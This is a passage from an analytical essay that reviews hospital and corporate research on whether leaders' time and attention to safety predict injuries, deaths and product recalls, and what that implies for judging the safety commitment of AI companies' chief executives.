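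The extra talk seems to have come with safer workplaces. Firms with many analysts (at the 75th percentile) had 1.27 fewer injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers than firms with few (at the 25th), a difference of about 16% of the average rate. Some companies also lost analysts because a brokerage closed or merged, for reasons unrelated to conditions in their factories. Afterwards, injury rates at their workplaces were about 33% higher than at similar ones elsewhere. So outside scrutiny apparently led firms both to discuss safety more and to injure fewer people. Scrutiny is therefore a confounder, because it would cause firms that talked more to have fewer accidents even if the talking prevented none.

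A chief executive will say more about safety to a legislative committee than to investors, so a count of words about safety mostly reflects the occasion. Comparing executives' answers to the same question before the same kind of audience would be fairer. Earnings calls come close to this for Alphabet and Meta, but privately owned developers don't have to hold them.

### What counts as safety work?

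Even with a complete calendar, someone would have to decide which hours were safety work, and earlier researchers found this kind of sorting difficult. Mintzberg planned to sort activities by business function but gave up. He couldn't tell whether a monthly report of sales and production figures belonged under marketing, manufacturing or control. McCann sometimes learned a discussion's purpose only near its end, and then recoded it.

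Time spent on safety is especially hard to separate from time spent on other work at AI companies. One meeting before a launch may cover alignment research (whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended), product quality, security against theft, regulation and publicity. Some work also serves two purposes. For example, stopping a model from inventing medical facts makes it both safer and easier to sell.

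Researchers who code leaders' time have to decide which subjects count and how to divide a meeting that covers several. Mintzberg assigned each meeting to its most important purpose, and called it a "review" if several seemed equally important. Tengblad let the executives tick every category that applied and calculated the time in two ways. Gross time gives each category ticked the full length of the meeting, while net time divides the length equally among them. A one-hour meeting with four ticks therefore counts as an hour for each category in gross time and 15 minutes for each in net time.

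A scheme for an AI company might work as follows:

1. List the subjects of each calendar entry, with the minutes spent on each if anyone noted them and equal shares if not.
2. Code a subject as *core* safety work if the discussion could change how the company researches, tests, safeguards, secures or releases its models.
3. Code it as *outward* work if it concerns the dangers or regulation of AI but is mainly for legislators, regulators, journalists or the public.
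4. Code everything else as *other*.
5. Have a second person code the same entries without seeing the first set of codes, and publish how often the two agree.

The table applies this scheme to five invented entries from a 60-hour week with no other safety work. All figures are in hours except those in the last row.

| Calendar entry | Length | Core, by main purpose | Core, split by subject | Core and outward, split by subject | Core and outward, whole entry |
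|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch meeting: alignment tests, product quality, security, briefing regulators, publicity | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2 |
| One-to-one with the head of alignment research about test results | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Talks with a data-centre supplier: one-third security, two-thirds price | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Lunch with legislators about an AI safety bill | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
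| Interview about the dangers of AI | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 8 | 1 | 2.3 | 6.2 | 8 |
| Share of the week | 13.3% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 10.3% | 13.3% |

Depending on how they are coded, the same five entries contain between one and eight hours of safety work. The biggest jump, from 2.3 hours to 6.2, comes from including outward work, so the choice of subjects matters more here than the rule for dividing meetings. A single judgement can also change the total. The "main purpose" column treats the launch meeting as product work, but a coder who thought its main purpose was to decide whether to release the model would count both hours as safety work, which would triple the column's total.

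Core work split by subject is probably the best of the four measures for judging a company's commitment, because it leaves out performances for an outside audience. It can be unfair, though, since a chief executive who spends lunch asking legislators for a law that would bind the company may do more for safety than in any internal meeting. That is a good reason to report outward work separately. Comparing one company's 13% with another's 4% is unsound without knowing how each arrived at its figure.

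### What measurement error does to a correlation

Random errors in a measure make a real link look weaker than it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences rather than error. It ranges from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure.

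If the true correlation between leaders' share of time on safety and their companies' commitment is 0.5, and the measures of time and commitment have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √(0.5 × 0.6), or 0.27. A correlation of 0.5 is statistically significant at the 5% level with 16 companies, but one of 0.27 needs more than 50.

There are far fewer leading AI companies than that. Even if leaders' time and companies' commitment were perfectly correlated, these two measures would typically show a correlation of about 0.55, below the 0.67 that a comparison of nine companies requires.

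Longer records measure a leader's time allocation more reliably. If a one-week diary has a reliability of 0.5 and weeks differ from one another at random, the average of 13 weeks has a reliability of about 0.93. This raises the observed correlation from 0.27 to 0.37. Most of the remaining shortfall from the true correlation comes from error in the measure of commitment, which a better diary doesn't reduce. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a launch or a scandal can dominate a whole quarter.

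Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. A company that exaggerates its chief executive's hours will probably exaggerate its testing too, and these shared errors can make the two measures correlate even if the actual hours and testing don't. A measure can also be reliable but badly defined. Two coders who both count every interview as safety work will agree perfectly on how to code interviews, even if some interviews have nothing to do with safety.

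## Hospital studies of leadership time and patient safety

Hospitals offer the closest thing to a test of whether leaders' time predicts safety. They are much easier to study than AI companies because there are thousands of them, they treat the same illnesses, and many in the United States report their results in a common format. Researchers have asked hospital boards and chief executives what share of board meetings goes to the quality of care, then compared the answers with how well the hospitals treated their patients.

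These studies still fit the question only loosely. "Quality" is broader than safety because the usual definition, from the US Institute of Medicine, also covers whether care is effective, timely, efficient, equitable and centred on the patient. Researchers also mostly measured how boards used their meetings, rather than how chief executives spent their time.

### Boards that spend more time on quality

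*The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* (Parand, Dopson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research published up to November 2010. It screened 15,447 titles and included 19 studies, 14 of them American. Only five compared what managers did with an objective measure of care, such as death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were. Most boards spent a quarter of their meeting time or less on quality. In one survey of American health systems, boards spent 23% of their meeting time on quality, 25% on finance and 27% on strategic planning.

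Vaughn and colleagues surveyed 413 American hospitals for a 2006 paper. According to a review by Parand and colleagues, hospitals whose boards spent more than a quarter of their time on quality had better scores on an index of deaths, illness and complications. The size of the difference is hard to tell from the review. It lists a score of 83 for these hospitals against an average of 100, but scores of 302 and 239 for two other practices that were also associated with better care, and these numbers don't seem to be on the same scale.

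Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein of Harvard published a larger survey in 2010. According to HealthLeaders Media's *Half of Nonprofit Hospital Boards Don't Value Clinical Quality as Top Concern* (2009), they started with 3,410 nonprofit hospitals that had public scores for treating heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. They picked 1,000 at random, with extra hospitals from the top and bottom tenths, and 722 board chairs replied. Parand and colleagues report that 42% of the boards spent at least 20% of their time on clinical quality, and that boards of high-performing hospitals were more likely to do so. If there were no real link, a gap that large would appear in about one in a thousand samples.

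Clinical quality was also part of the chief executive's performance evaluation at 60% of the top hospitals and 30% of the bottom ones. *Governing for Quality in a ‘No-Outcome, No-Income’ World* (Nash and Totten, 2010) reports that 91% of boards at top hospitals regularly reviewed a dashboard (a short table of quality measures), compared with 62% at bottom hospitals.

These percentages suggest roughly how much an outsider could learn from such facts. Suppose a hospital is equally likely to be in the top group or the bottom one. If its chief executive's evaluation includes quality, the probability that it is a top hospital rises to 67%. If its board reviews a dashboard, the probability rises only to 59%, because most boards at bottom hospitals do too. But if the board doesn't review one, the probability drops to 19%. So the absence of a common practice can be more informative than its presence.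 These facts would be weaker evidence about ordinary hospitals, which are harder to tell apart than the best and the worst.

### Which practices went with fewer deaths

In *Board oversight of quality* (2009), Jiang, Lockee and colleagues examined how particular board practices related to treatment and deaths at 490 hospitals. Their information about boards came from a survey of hospital and health-system chief executives in the first half of 2006, which the same team had described in *Board engagement in quality* (2008). They assessed treatment with 20 measures of whether patients received the recommended care, and deaths with a combined score adjusted for patients' risk.

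The table gives some of the results, as Parand and colleagues report them. A higher treatment score is better, as is a lower mortality score.

| Board practice | Treatment score, with and without the practice | Mortality score, with and without the practice | Significant link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a quality committee | 83.8% and 80.2% | 6.2 and 7.9 | Yes |
| Sets strategic goals for quality | 82.8% and 80.3% | 6.6 and 7.9 | Yes |
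| Helps to set the hospital's quality agenda | 83.2% and 80.9% | 6.4 and 7.7 | Yes |
| Has a specific item on quality in meetings | 83.2% and 78.5% | 6.5 and 8.6 | Yes |
| Links executives' evaluations to quality and safety | 83.1% and 80.4% | 6.6 and 7.6 | Yes |
| Hears what the hospital did after adverse events | 82.5% and 81.8% | 7.0 and 6.6 | No |
| Takes part in approving doctors' credentials | 82.8% and 81.5% | 6.9 and 6.9 | No |
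| Educates its members about quality | 82.8% and 81.9% | 7.0 and 6.9 | No |

These practices don't include the share of meeting time. The closest is having a specific agenda item on quality, which had the largest gaps in the table. In the 2006 survey, 75% of chief executives said most or all of their board's meetings had such an item. Hospitals without one were unusual, and their boards may also have been neglecting many other things.

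Hearing about corrective action after adverse events had no significant link with either measure, possibly because boards at dangerous hospitals have more adverse events to hear about.

A follow-up study, *Enhancing board oversight on quality of hospital care*, found more practices associated with better treatment or fewer deaths, including requiring major new clinical programmes to meet quality criteria and requiring the hospital to report its performance to the public. Both restrict what the hospital can do later, so they are closer to commitments than to time spent on safety. An AI developer's safety framework is supposed to set roughly the first kind of requirement for new models.

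### Why the surveys are weak evidence

All but one of the 19 studies that Parand and colleagues reviewed were cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers measured everything at about the same time and couldn't tell whether boards started spending more time on quality before or after care improved. The reviewers judged that only one study adjusted properly for confounders.

Money is an obvious confounder. A rich hospital can afford enough nurses and good equipment, and its board doesn't have to spend as much time on deficits. It will tend to have both better care and more board time for quality, even if that time doesn't improve care. HealthLeaders Media suggests that good hospitals may also simply have better chief executives, in which case it might not matter what their boards discuss. Jha and Epstein themselves say they "cannot affirm a causal link".

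A made-up example shows how large a gap a confounder could create. In it, 50 well-run hospitals have a mortality score of 6 and 50 badly run ones have a score of 8. In the first group 60% of boards spend a lot of time on quality, compared with 30% in the second, but that time has no effect on mortality. Hospitals with attentive boards would still have an average score of 6.7, compared with 7.3 for the others. That gap is a little over half the size of the smallest significant one in the table, so a stronger confounder or a real effect would be needed to produce what Jiang and colleagues found.

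The time figures are also uncertain, since nearly all of them came from the leaders themselves. In one study of 30 hospitals, chief executives said their boards devoted 35% of meetings to quality, while the chairs said 27%. Larger surveys were more consistent. In the 2006 survey, 41% of chief executives said their boards spent over 20% of meeting time on quality, and Jha and Epstein's survey of chairs, published four years later, found almost the same share. Leaders can also misjudge how well their hospitals perform. Nash and Totten report that 58% of chairs at low-performing hospitals thought their hospital was better than typical. The Incidental Economist's *Quality in the board room—not just the operating room—can save lives* (2015) quotes Jha's explanation that most board members are community leaders who serve to support fund-raising. Such members could discuss quality at length without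 recognising bad results.

Parand and colleagues conclude that boards should spend more than 20–25% of their time on quality. I doubt that the evidence supports a threshold.

The two cut-offs probably reflect how the questionnaires grouped the answers, and no study tested whether going from 19% to 21% makes a difference. The reviewers add that time spent on quality "may not necessarily be well spent".

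They also found contrary evidence. Six studies suggested that managers' involvement helped, and six suggested that it had little, no or even a negative effect. Three studies were in both groups because they tested many practices and got mixed results. In a study of 14 hospitals' efforts to prevent infections, a committed chief executive helped but wasn't always necessary if other leaders were committed. That fits Aghion and Tirole's account of when a boss can safely leave decisions to a subordinate. In another study, of 16 nurse managers at one hospital, raising the share of their time spent on quality improvement from 2.5% to 5% was associated with a fall of about 8% in their staff's productivity. Productivity isn't a measure of safety, but the result suggests that managers' time has other valuable uses.

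### Later surveys

Botje, Klazinga and colleagues (2014), in *Is having quality as an item on the executive board agenda*, did more to control for confounders. They studied 155 hospitals in seven European countries and adjusted for each hospital's country, size, ownership and teaching status, and for whether its chief executive had a background in healthcare. Hospitals whose executive boards discussed quality at every meeting scored 2.5 points higher on a 27-point index of quality management than hospitals whose boards rarely or never discussed it.

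Part of this link is built in, because the index includes the board's monitoring of quality. Inspectors also visited 63 of the hospitals and scored them on two other scales. Hospitals whose boards discussed quality at every meeting again scored higher, but with so few hospitals neither difference was statistically significant. None of the three scales measured what happened to patients. Botje and colleagues also point out that a hospital with an elaborate quality system may need more meetings to discuss it, in which case the system would lead to the discussions rather than result from them.

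Other studies mostly agree. Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015), in *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, found a link between these practices and clinical quality in data from the United States and England. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, an Australian study from 2019, describes the associations between board engagement and quality as generally small but significant. Taylor, Clay-Williams and colleagues (2015), in *High performing hospitals*, reviewed 19 interview-based studies and identified senior management support as one of seven recurring themes. But seven of those studies looked only at high performers, so they could not show whether managers at worse hospitals were just as supportive.

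*The impact of management practices on relative patient mortality* (Salehnejad, Ali and Proudlove, 2022) followed English hospital trusts for five years. Trusts with high or low mortality tended to stay that way, and the differences were associated with a measure of management practices taken from staff surveys. A trust's mortality this year is therefore the place to start when predicting its mortality next year. The surveys of board time didn't test whether adding board time improves that prediction.

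### Sending executives to the wards

An experiment can avoid confounding by randomly assigning how leaders spend their time. Researchers have done this with executive walk rounds, in which senior managers visit a ward to ask staff about dangers to patients.

*The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (Thomas, Sexton and colleagues, 2005) reports the first detailed trial, at a 711-bed teaching hospital in Houston. The researchers divided the hospital into 23 units and randomly assigned 11 to receive visits and 12 to carry on as usual. Six vice-presidents and assistant vice-presidents visited the units they supervised three times, about four weeks apart, for 30 to 60 minutes each time. They asked staff questions such as whether there had been any near misses, and promised that nobody would get in trouble for answering. At the end of each visit, they asked the staff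 present to tell two colleagues about it.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether the visits affected safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how much safety counts in their organisation. They measured it by survey on a 100-point scale. After the visits, nurses in the visited units averaged 78.3 and nurses in the other units 77.9, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers found no effect on other staff either.

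Nurses who remembered taking part were more positive. The 85 participants in visited units averaged 81.0, while the 198 nurses in control units who hadn't taken part averaged 74.9. About 71% of the participants agreed that senior leaders listened to them and cared about their concerns, compared with 54% of the non-participants. Thomas and colleagues emphasise this result in their conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence than the main comparison because individual nurses were not randomly assigned to take part. The researchers acknowledge that the visits took place only during the day, and that nurses could be too busy to attend or choose not to.

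The published averages give another reason for doubt. Control units averaged 77.9 overall, and the nurses there who said they hadn't taken part averaged 74.9, so the remaining control nurses must have averaged roughly 82. That is about as high as the participants in visited units scored, yet only a few of these control nurses had met an executive, while working in another unit. Others were unsure or didn't answer the question. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore reflect differences between nurses who answered "no" and those who didn't, regardless of whether an executive visited their ward.

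The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the visits were brief. By the second survey, the hospital had dealt with eight of the twelve main themes staff had raised, mostly through minor changes. Thomas and colleagues didn't measure errors or injuries.

### Eighteen months of walking around

Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, tested a longer programme in many more hospitals. They recruited 92 randomly selected American hospitals for a safety survey, then randomly chose 24 of them to run the programme from January 2005. Random selection matters because hospitals that volunteer for such programmes probably have unusually keen managers.

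The programme worked in cycles of about three months, each devoted to one work area, such as an emergency department or intensive care unit:

1. Senior managers, who could include the chief executive, each spent between 30 minutes and two hours watching staff work.
2. They held a meeting where staff could talk about the area's strengths and weaknesses in safety.
3. Senior managers, the area's own manager and some of its staff listed the problems and decided what to do about them.
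4. The hospital acted on the problems it had selected, and managers were supposed to tell staff what had changed.

Four of the 24 hospitals dropped out, including one that went out of business and one that was bought by another organisation. The paper gives the number running the programme as 19 in some places and 20 in others. The main analysis compared 56 work areas with 138 similar areas in 48 control hospitals. Before and after the 18 months, nurses used a five-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that quality and safety were improving.

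The average rating fell from 3.78 to 3.69 in the areas with the programme, although Tucker and Singer had expected it to help. The average stayed at 3.8 in the control areas. After adjustment for the type of area, its starting score and hospital features, the programme lowered ratings by 0.17 points.

That effect is small, and its margin of error runs from about −0.33 to −0.01, so the true effect could be close to zero. Only about five nurses per work area answered the second survey, and 20 of the 68 control hospitals never completed it. The safest conclusion is that the visits didn't produce the improvement their supporters expected.

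It is also possible that ratings fell while safety stayed the same or improved. Managers had spent months asking nurses to think about what could go wrong, which might have made the nurses more pessimistic. Tucker and Singer had to rely on nurses' opinions because hospitals wouldn't share their records of safety incidents. When public data on deaths, readmissions and treatment later became available, they tried it and found no significant link with the programme.

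### When the visits helped and when they hurt

Results ranged from a fall of 2.25 points in one work area to a rise of 1.33 in another. Tucker and Singer think they differed because of what managers did about the problems they heard. On average, staff identified 19 problems in each area and the hospital acted on 11 of them.

In one of the most improved wards, the medication room was too small for two nurses to prepare drugs at once. Senior managers watched them struggle, discussed the problem with staff and moved the room to a larger space. The ward's score rose from 3.6 to 4.7. At another hospital, emergency staff complained about long waits for laboratory results. The manager spent an entire meeting getting them to rank their problems by importance, which left no time to discuss solutions. The department solved none of the problems, and its score fell from 4.4 to 3.0.

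Two patterns support this account. Ratings improved more where a larger share of the solved problems were easy ones that the hospital could fix within 30 days. They also improved more where senior managers took responsibility for a larger share of problems. Solving the problems that staff had rated most serious and frequent made no detectable difference.

Tucker and Singer overstate the size of these effects. They write that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of problems assigned to senior managers went with a rise of 0.79 points, but 0.79 appears to be the estimated effect of assigning them all of the problems rather than none. One standard deviation is 23 percentage points, which gives a rise of about 0.18 points. That would still be enough to cancel out the programme's average harm. By the same calculation, a typical increase in the share of easy problems went with a rise of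 about 0.27 points, not the full point they report.

The same analysis includes the number of visits each area received, the trial's closest measure of leaders' time. Each additional visit was associated with a fall of 0.04 points, after adjusting for how many problems the hospital solved and how many it assigned to senior managers. This result just misses the usual standard for statistical significance, so it isn't good evidence that extra visits do harm, but it also doesn't support the idea that more of a leader's time is better in itself.

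These comparisons are weaker evidence than the trial's main result because hospitals chose which problems to solve and who should be responsible. Good managers may take responsibility for problems and also have happier nurses for other reasons. The finding about easy problems also came from only 24 work areas in eight hospitals.

Tucker says in *‘Management by Walking Around’ programs in hospitals may do more harm* (Harvard School of Public Health, 2014) that the programme can backfire when managers fail to meet the expectations it raises. A safety officer at one of the hospitals also noticed that asking about problems made staff more aware of them, and that if nothing happened it became "a bone of contention".

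### Later research on executive visits

Most later studies are more favourable, but few are randomised. *Providing Feedback Following Leadership Walkrounds is Associated with Better Patient Safety Culture* (Sexton, Adair and colleagues, 2017) covered 31 American hospitals and found that staff who heard what had happened after the visits were more positive about safety, more engaged and less burned out. This fits Tucker and Singer's explanation, but hospitals that are good at telling staff about changes are probably good at other things too, which could also account for the result.

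*Walkrounds in practice* (2014) describes another way for visits to go wrong.

 

*Walkrounds in practice* warns that visits can become surveillance, which alienates staff and gives executives unreliable information. An executive who comes to inspect will hear about fewer problems than one who spends the same amount of time listening.

The results in *Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital* (Almohanna and Alharbi, 2026) are hard to interpret because the study had no control group. At this Saudi hospital, the share of positive answers on a safety culture survey rose from 69% in August 2023 to 79% in August 2025. Formal walk rounds began only in January 2025, and leaders made 27 in the six months the study covers. Over the same two years, the hospital gained accreditation and ran a separate programme to reduce harm, and the share of staff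 who answered the survey rose from 37% to 68%. Almohanna and Alharbi say they did not isolate the effect of the rounds. They also classified 51 of the actions that followed and judged only 12 to be strong, meaning changes to the system that don't depend on staff remembering to be careful.

Very few studies have checked whether patients benefit from leadership walkarounds. Foster and Mazur (2023) reviewed 12 studies in *Impact of leadership walkarounds on operational, cultural and clinical outcomes*. Only one assessed clinical outcomes, according to *Leadership walkarounds improve operational, cultural outcomes*, a summary by AONL, an association of nurse leaders. Tucker and Singer cite a British evaluation of a broader improvement programme that included executive visits, which found that participating hospitals did no better than controls on a variety of measures.

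### Why the surveys and trials disagree

The surveys and the trials conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The surveys compare hospitals whose boards chose to spend more time on quality with hospitals whose boards didn't. That choice may be a sign of good management, enough money or real concern for patients, any of which could improve care. In a trial, researchers choose at random which wards executives visit, so a visit reveals nothing about the executive's priorities. Time spent on quality could therefore predict good care in the surveys even if assigning more of it doesn't improve care.

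The surveys measured treatment and deaths, while the trials measured nurses' opinions. No trial has randomly assigned boards to spend more time on quality and then counted deaths, so the surveys' most important finding remains untested.

The amount of time leaders spent also differed greatly. A board that gives quality a quarter of its meetings does so year after year, and can use that time to set goals, approve budgets and judge the chief executive. In Houston, each unit got at most three hours of an executive's time. In Tucker and Singer's trial, work areas received an average of 3.4 visits over 18 months. Results from such small amounts of time don't show that a large and lasting change in leaders' time would also fail.

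### From hospitals to AI companies

The chief executive of an AI company has a different role in safety from a hospital board or an executive visiting a ward. A board's main power is over the chief executive, so the hospital surveys may be a better guide to the value of an attentive board than to the value of an attentive chief executive. A visiting vice-president mostly hears about problems and passes them on. The head of an AI company can immediately delay a release or move computing power to the safety team, so an hour of their time could achieve more than an hour in either kind of hospital study. It could also achieve nothing if they listen to the safety team's worries and then release the model on schedule anyway. Tucker and Singer's results suggest that this might be worse than not asking, at least for the team's morale.

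Tucker and Singer's finding about easy problems is harder to apply to AI companies. Many hospital dangers are small and frequent, and fixing a cramped medication room helps every day. Some of the gravest risks from AI are rare or have never happened, and may be very hard to fix. An AI company could fix dozens of minor safety issues and please its staff without addressing the most dangerous one. It would probably still do well on a survey like Tucker and Singer's.

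Hospital leaders also get much better feedback than the heads of AI companies. Patients die or recover within weeks, and a board can compare its figures with those of hundreds of other hospitals. Even so, most chairs of the low-performing hospitals in Jha and Epstein's survey thought their hospital was above average. The head of an AI company has test results and incident reports but few agreed standards to compare them with, so he or she could spend many hours on safety with even less idea of whether the work was succeeding.

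## Company records on CEOs, founders, injuries and recalls

Studies of ordinary companies get closer to the question in one way, because they compare injuries to workers or recalls of faulty products with characteristics of chief executives rather than boards. But none of the main studies measured how many hours chief executives spent on safety. Most used facts available for hundreds of companies, such as how the chief executive was paid, how long they had been in the job and whether they founded the company.

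### From the chief executive to the front line

Most chief executives rarely meet the workers who get hurt. To find out how chief executives might still affect injuries, Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016), in *Safety in the C-Suite*, surveyed 2,714 frontline employees, 1,398 supervisors and 229 senior managers at 54 organisations in Saskatchewan, Canada. Each group described the people above it. (Sean Tucker, the lead author, is not the Tucker of the hospital trial.)

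Where senior managers thought the chief executive cared about safety, supervisors tended to report a better safety climate across the organisation. Where supervisors reported a better climate, employees said their supervisors gave safety more support, and employees with more support reported fewer injuries. The chief executive's influence was therefore indirect. Most of these links are between reports from different groups of people, so a few employees who rated everything highly couldn't have produced the whole pattern. The link between support and injuries is weaker evidence, because the same employees reported both.

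*Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016) gives simpler figures from 65 organisations in the same project. Senior managers rated their chief executive's commitment to safety, and these ratings had a correlation of −0.33 with injuries that kept employees off work. If you picked two of these organisations at random, the one with the more committed chief executive would have fewer such injuries roughly 61% of the time.

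The correlations along the chain were 0.63 between the chief executive's commitment and top management's, 0.82 between top management's and supervisors', and −0.47 between supervisors' commitment and injuries. If influence passed only down this chain, the correlation between the chief executive's commitment and injuries would be 0.63 × 0.82 × −0.47, or about −0.24. That is close to the −0.33 Tucker found, given the small sample. Top management's commitment correlated more strongly with injuries (−0.54) than the chief executive's did, although employees supplied both figures.

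Senior managers judged the chief executive on ten statements, such as that he or she gives safety staff the power they need, and considers safety when setting production schedules and promoting people. None of the statements concerned hours spent on safety. Some of these actions take time, but most are decisions in which the chief executive weighs safety against something else.

Thirty-one organisations took part two years in a row. The chief executive's commitment in the first year had a correlation of −0.35 with lost-time injuries in the second, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.42, for whether senior managers' performance reviews covered safety. In the 54 organisations, such reviews also made up for a chief executive whom senior managers rated poorly on ethics. An outsider could ask an AI company about its performance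 reviews much more easily than about its chief executive's diary.

Tucker calls this "moderate to strong evidence" that top leaders drive safety. The evidence that they *predict* it is reasonable, but he found no link with minor injuries in a larger group of 102 organisations. The sample was also unusual, because many of the organisations had signed a provincial safety charter. The researchers posted about 1,000 invitations to organisations that hadn't, and only 1% responded. Any link may also exist because well-run organisations have both a conscientious chief executive and safe workplaces.

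### Stock options and founders

Incentives might matter as much as attitudes. A stock option gives a chief executive the right to buy shares at a set price. Options reward taking risks because the executive gains if the share price rises but loses nothing on the option if it falls.

In *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) tested whether those risks extend to product safety. They studied 386 chief executives of public companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2004 and 2011. According to the NC State ERM Initiative's summary, also titled *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, the companies made food, drink or medical devices, and the researchers took recalls from the FDA's weekly enforcement reports. When options made up a larger share of a chief executive's pay over two years, the company was more likely to recall a product the next year.

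This link was weaker under long-serving chief executives, and founders were "more or less immune" to it, according to Gilroy (2015), in *Throwing caution to the wind*, the researchers' university's announcement. It would be easy to conclude that founders have fewer recalls, but that doesn't follow. A simplified version of the comparison is

chance of a recall = *a* + *b* × options + *c* × founder + *d* × options × founder

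where "options" is the share of pay in options and "founder" is 1 for a founder and 0 for anyone else. The effect of options is *b* under a hired chief executive and *b* + *d* under a founder. If founders are immune, *b* + *d* is about zero. That leaves *c*, the difference between a founder and a hired chief executive when neither has any options, completely open.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company run by a hired chief executive has a 10% chance of a recall if none of the executive's pay is in options and a 20% chance if half of it is. One founder's company might have a 5% chance with or without options, and another's a 25% chance. Options make no difference at either founder's company, but the first is safer than the companies run by hired executives and the second is more dangerous.

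Haga, Huhtamäki and Sundvik (2021), in *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce*, compared workplace injuries under founders and other chief executives, using 31,924 yearly records from American workplaces between 2002 and 2011. Safety+Health's *Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces* (2021) reports that workplaces had 1.75 fewer injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers if the chief executive also chaired the board, but more if the chief executive had founded the company. The magazine doesn't give the size of the founder effect, so it isn't clear whether to expect more or fewer injuries when a founder also chairs the board.

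Growth, rather than having a founder in charge, could explain some of the extra injuries at founder-led companies. These companies tend to be younger and to grow faster, and new workers have more accidents.

Owners who manage safety themselves don't seem to do well either. *Who should manage worker safety to reduce occupational accidents* (2025), which uses European workplace surveys from 2014 and 2019, reports more accidents where owners managed safety, even after adjusting for workplace size. Small workplaces did better with an employee representative managing safety, and larger ones with a dedicated safety officer.

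Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring a leader's own safety work, and it suggests that such work can be a bad sign. Owners may have stepped in because accidents were already common, or because they didn't want to pay for a specialist. In either case, the owner's involvement would be a useful warning to outsiders, even if it did no harm.

Research on product quality is more favorable to founders, or at least to their families. Saim Kashmiri and Jacob Brower followed 116 large American companies for six years. Family-owned companies had fewer product-harm crises, and founding families protected their products better when a family member was chairman or chief executive, according to Smith School of Business' *Product-Harm Management, Before the Harm*. Families can keep control for generations after the founder has gone, so this isn't a test of founders either, but it weakens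 the claim that founders are generally careless.

### Who is willing to announce a recall?

Recall counts are also hard to interpret, because a recall means both that a product was faulty and that the company admitted it. A company with few recalls may have good products, or it may have kept quiet about faulty ones.

Mayo, Ball and Mills (2022), in *CEO Tenure and Recall Risk Management in the Consumer Products Industry*, studied 125 American companies that made 584 voluntary recalls and appointed 307 new chief executives between 1992 and 2016. Recalls were 77% more common in roughly the first three years of a chief executive's tenure than later. The researchers think this is because new chief executives can blame their predecessors. The early rise was larger when the company had forced out the previous chief executive, which supports this explanation. The later fall was larger for recalls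 over which the company had more discretion, which suggests that some faults went unannounced.

A founder who has always run the company has no predecessor to blame. In *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021), Mayo gave the example of Peloton, whose co-founder and chief executive, John Foley, hesitated to recall hazardous treadmills. Mayo said Foley knew he would take the blame. But Peloton is one example chosen because it fits, and the researchers don't report comparing founders with other chief executives.

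Their findings also cast doubt on what Wowak and colleagues measured. The link between options and recalls was weakest among founders and long-serving chief executives. Options may have tempted them less, or they may have announced fewer of the recalls that options helped make necessary. Concealment is probably a smaller problem in the industries the FDA regulates, because the FDA watches them more closely than the regulator of treadmills watches its industries. But companies still usually decide for themselves when to recall a medical device.

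Many founders own a large part of their company, and ownership seems to slow recalls. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties*, by Ujjal Kumar Mukherjee and three colleagues, covers 2,144 recalls by 50 medical-device companies between 2002 and 2015. Recalls came 26 days later for every additional two percentage points of the company's shares that the chief executive owned. The delay was greater for the most dangerous defects. Mills estimates that FDA-regulated medical companies take about 90 days on average to recall a product after learning of a defect, so 26 more days is a long delay.

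Delaying recalls hurt shareholders too. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing*, waiting another three weeks nearly doubled the average stock market penalty. But the data include only recalls that eventually happened. They leave out any chief executive who kept quiet about a defect and never had to recall the device, so keeping quiet may succeed more often than these figures suggest.

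Kashmiri and Brower found that companies whose managers owned more shares had fewer product-harm crises. Both results could be right if owners take more care before selling a product but are slower to admit something has gone wrong. An AI company run by a founder with a large stake might similarly test its models well but be slow to disclose a flaw in one it has already released. The lower number of crises Kashmiri and Brower found could also partly reflect crises that never became public and so weren't counted.

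### Earnings pressure, temperament and experience

Even a chief executive who cares about safety has to meet targets. Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel studied companies whose profits matched or just beat analysts' forecasts, because many of these companies had probably strained to get there. Their injury rates were about 12% higher than those of other companies, according to ISHN's *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations* (2017). The researchers' evidence suggests that managers had cut spending on things such as training and oversight, and had asked employees to work harder.

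The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, at companies with many government contracts, and in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation. In each case, somebody other than the chief executive made injuries expensive for the company. Analysts seem to have two opposite effects. Bradley and colleagues found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, but analysts' forecasts also give managers a target to meet.

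A privately owned AI company has no quarterly forecast to beat, but it may have promised investors a launch date, which could have a similar effect. This kind of pressure is a confounder, as is falling behind a rival.

Some chief executives may resist it better than others. In *Better safe than sorry*, Qian, Balaji and colleagues (2024) distinguish a *prevention focus* (avoiding losses and harm) from a *promotion focus* (making gains). Large American companies with prevention-focused chief executives had fewer injuries between 2002 and 2011. The researchers argue that promotion-focused leaders impose heavier workloads, especially when growth opportunities are good. A chief executive's prevention focus made less difference to injuries when analysts downgraded the company.

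Earlier research found that promotion-focused chief executives take on more socially oriented initiatives. Someone who judged companies by these visible initiatives might therefore prefer those with more injuries.

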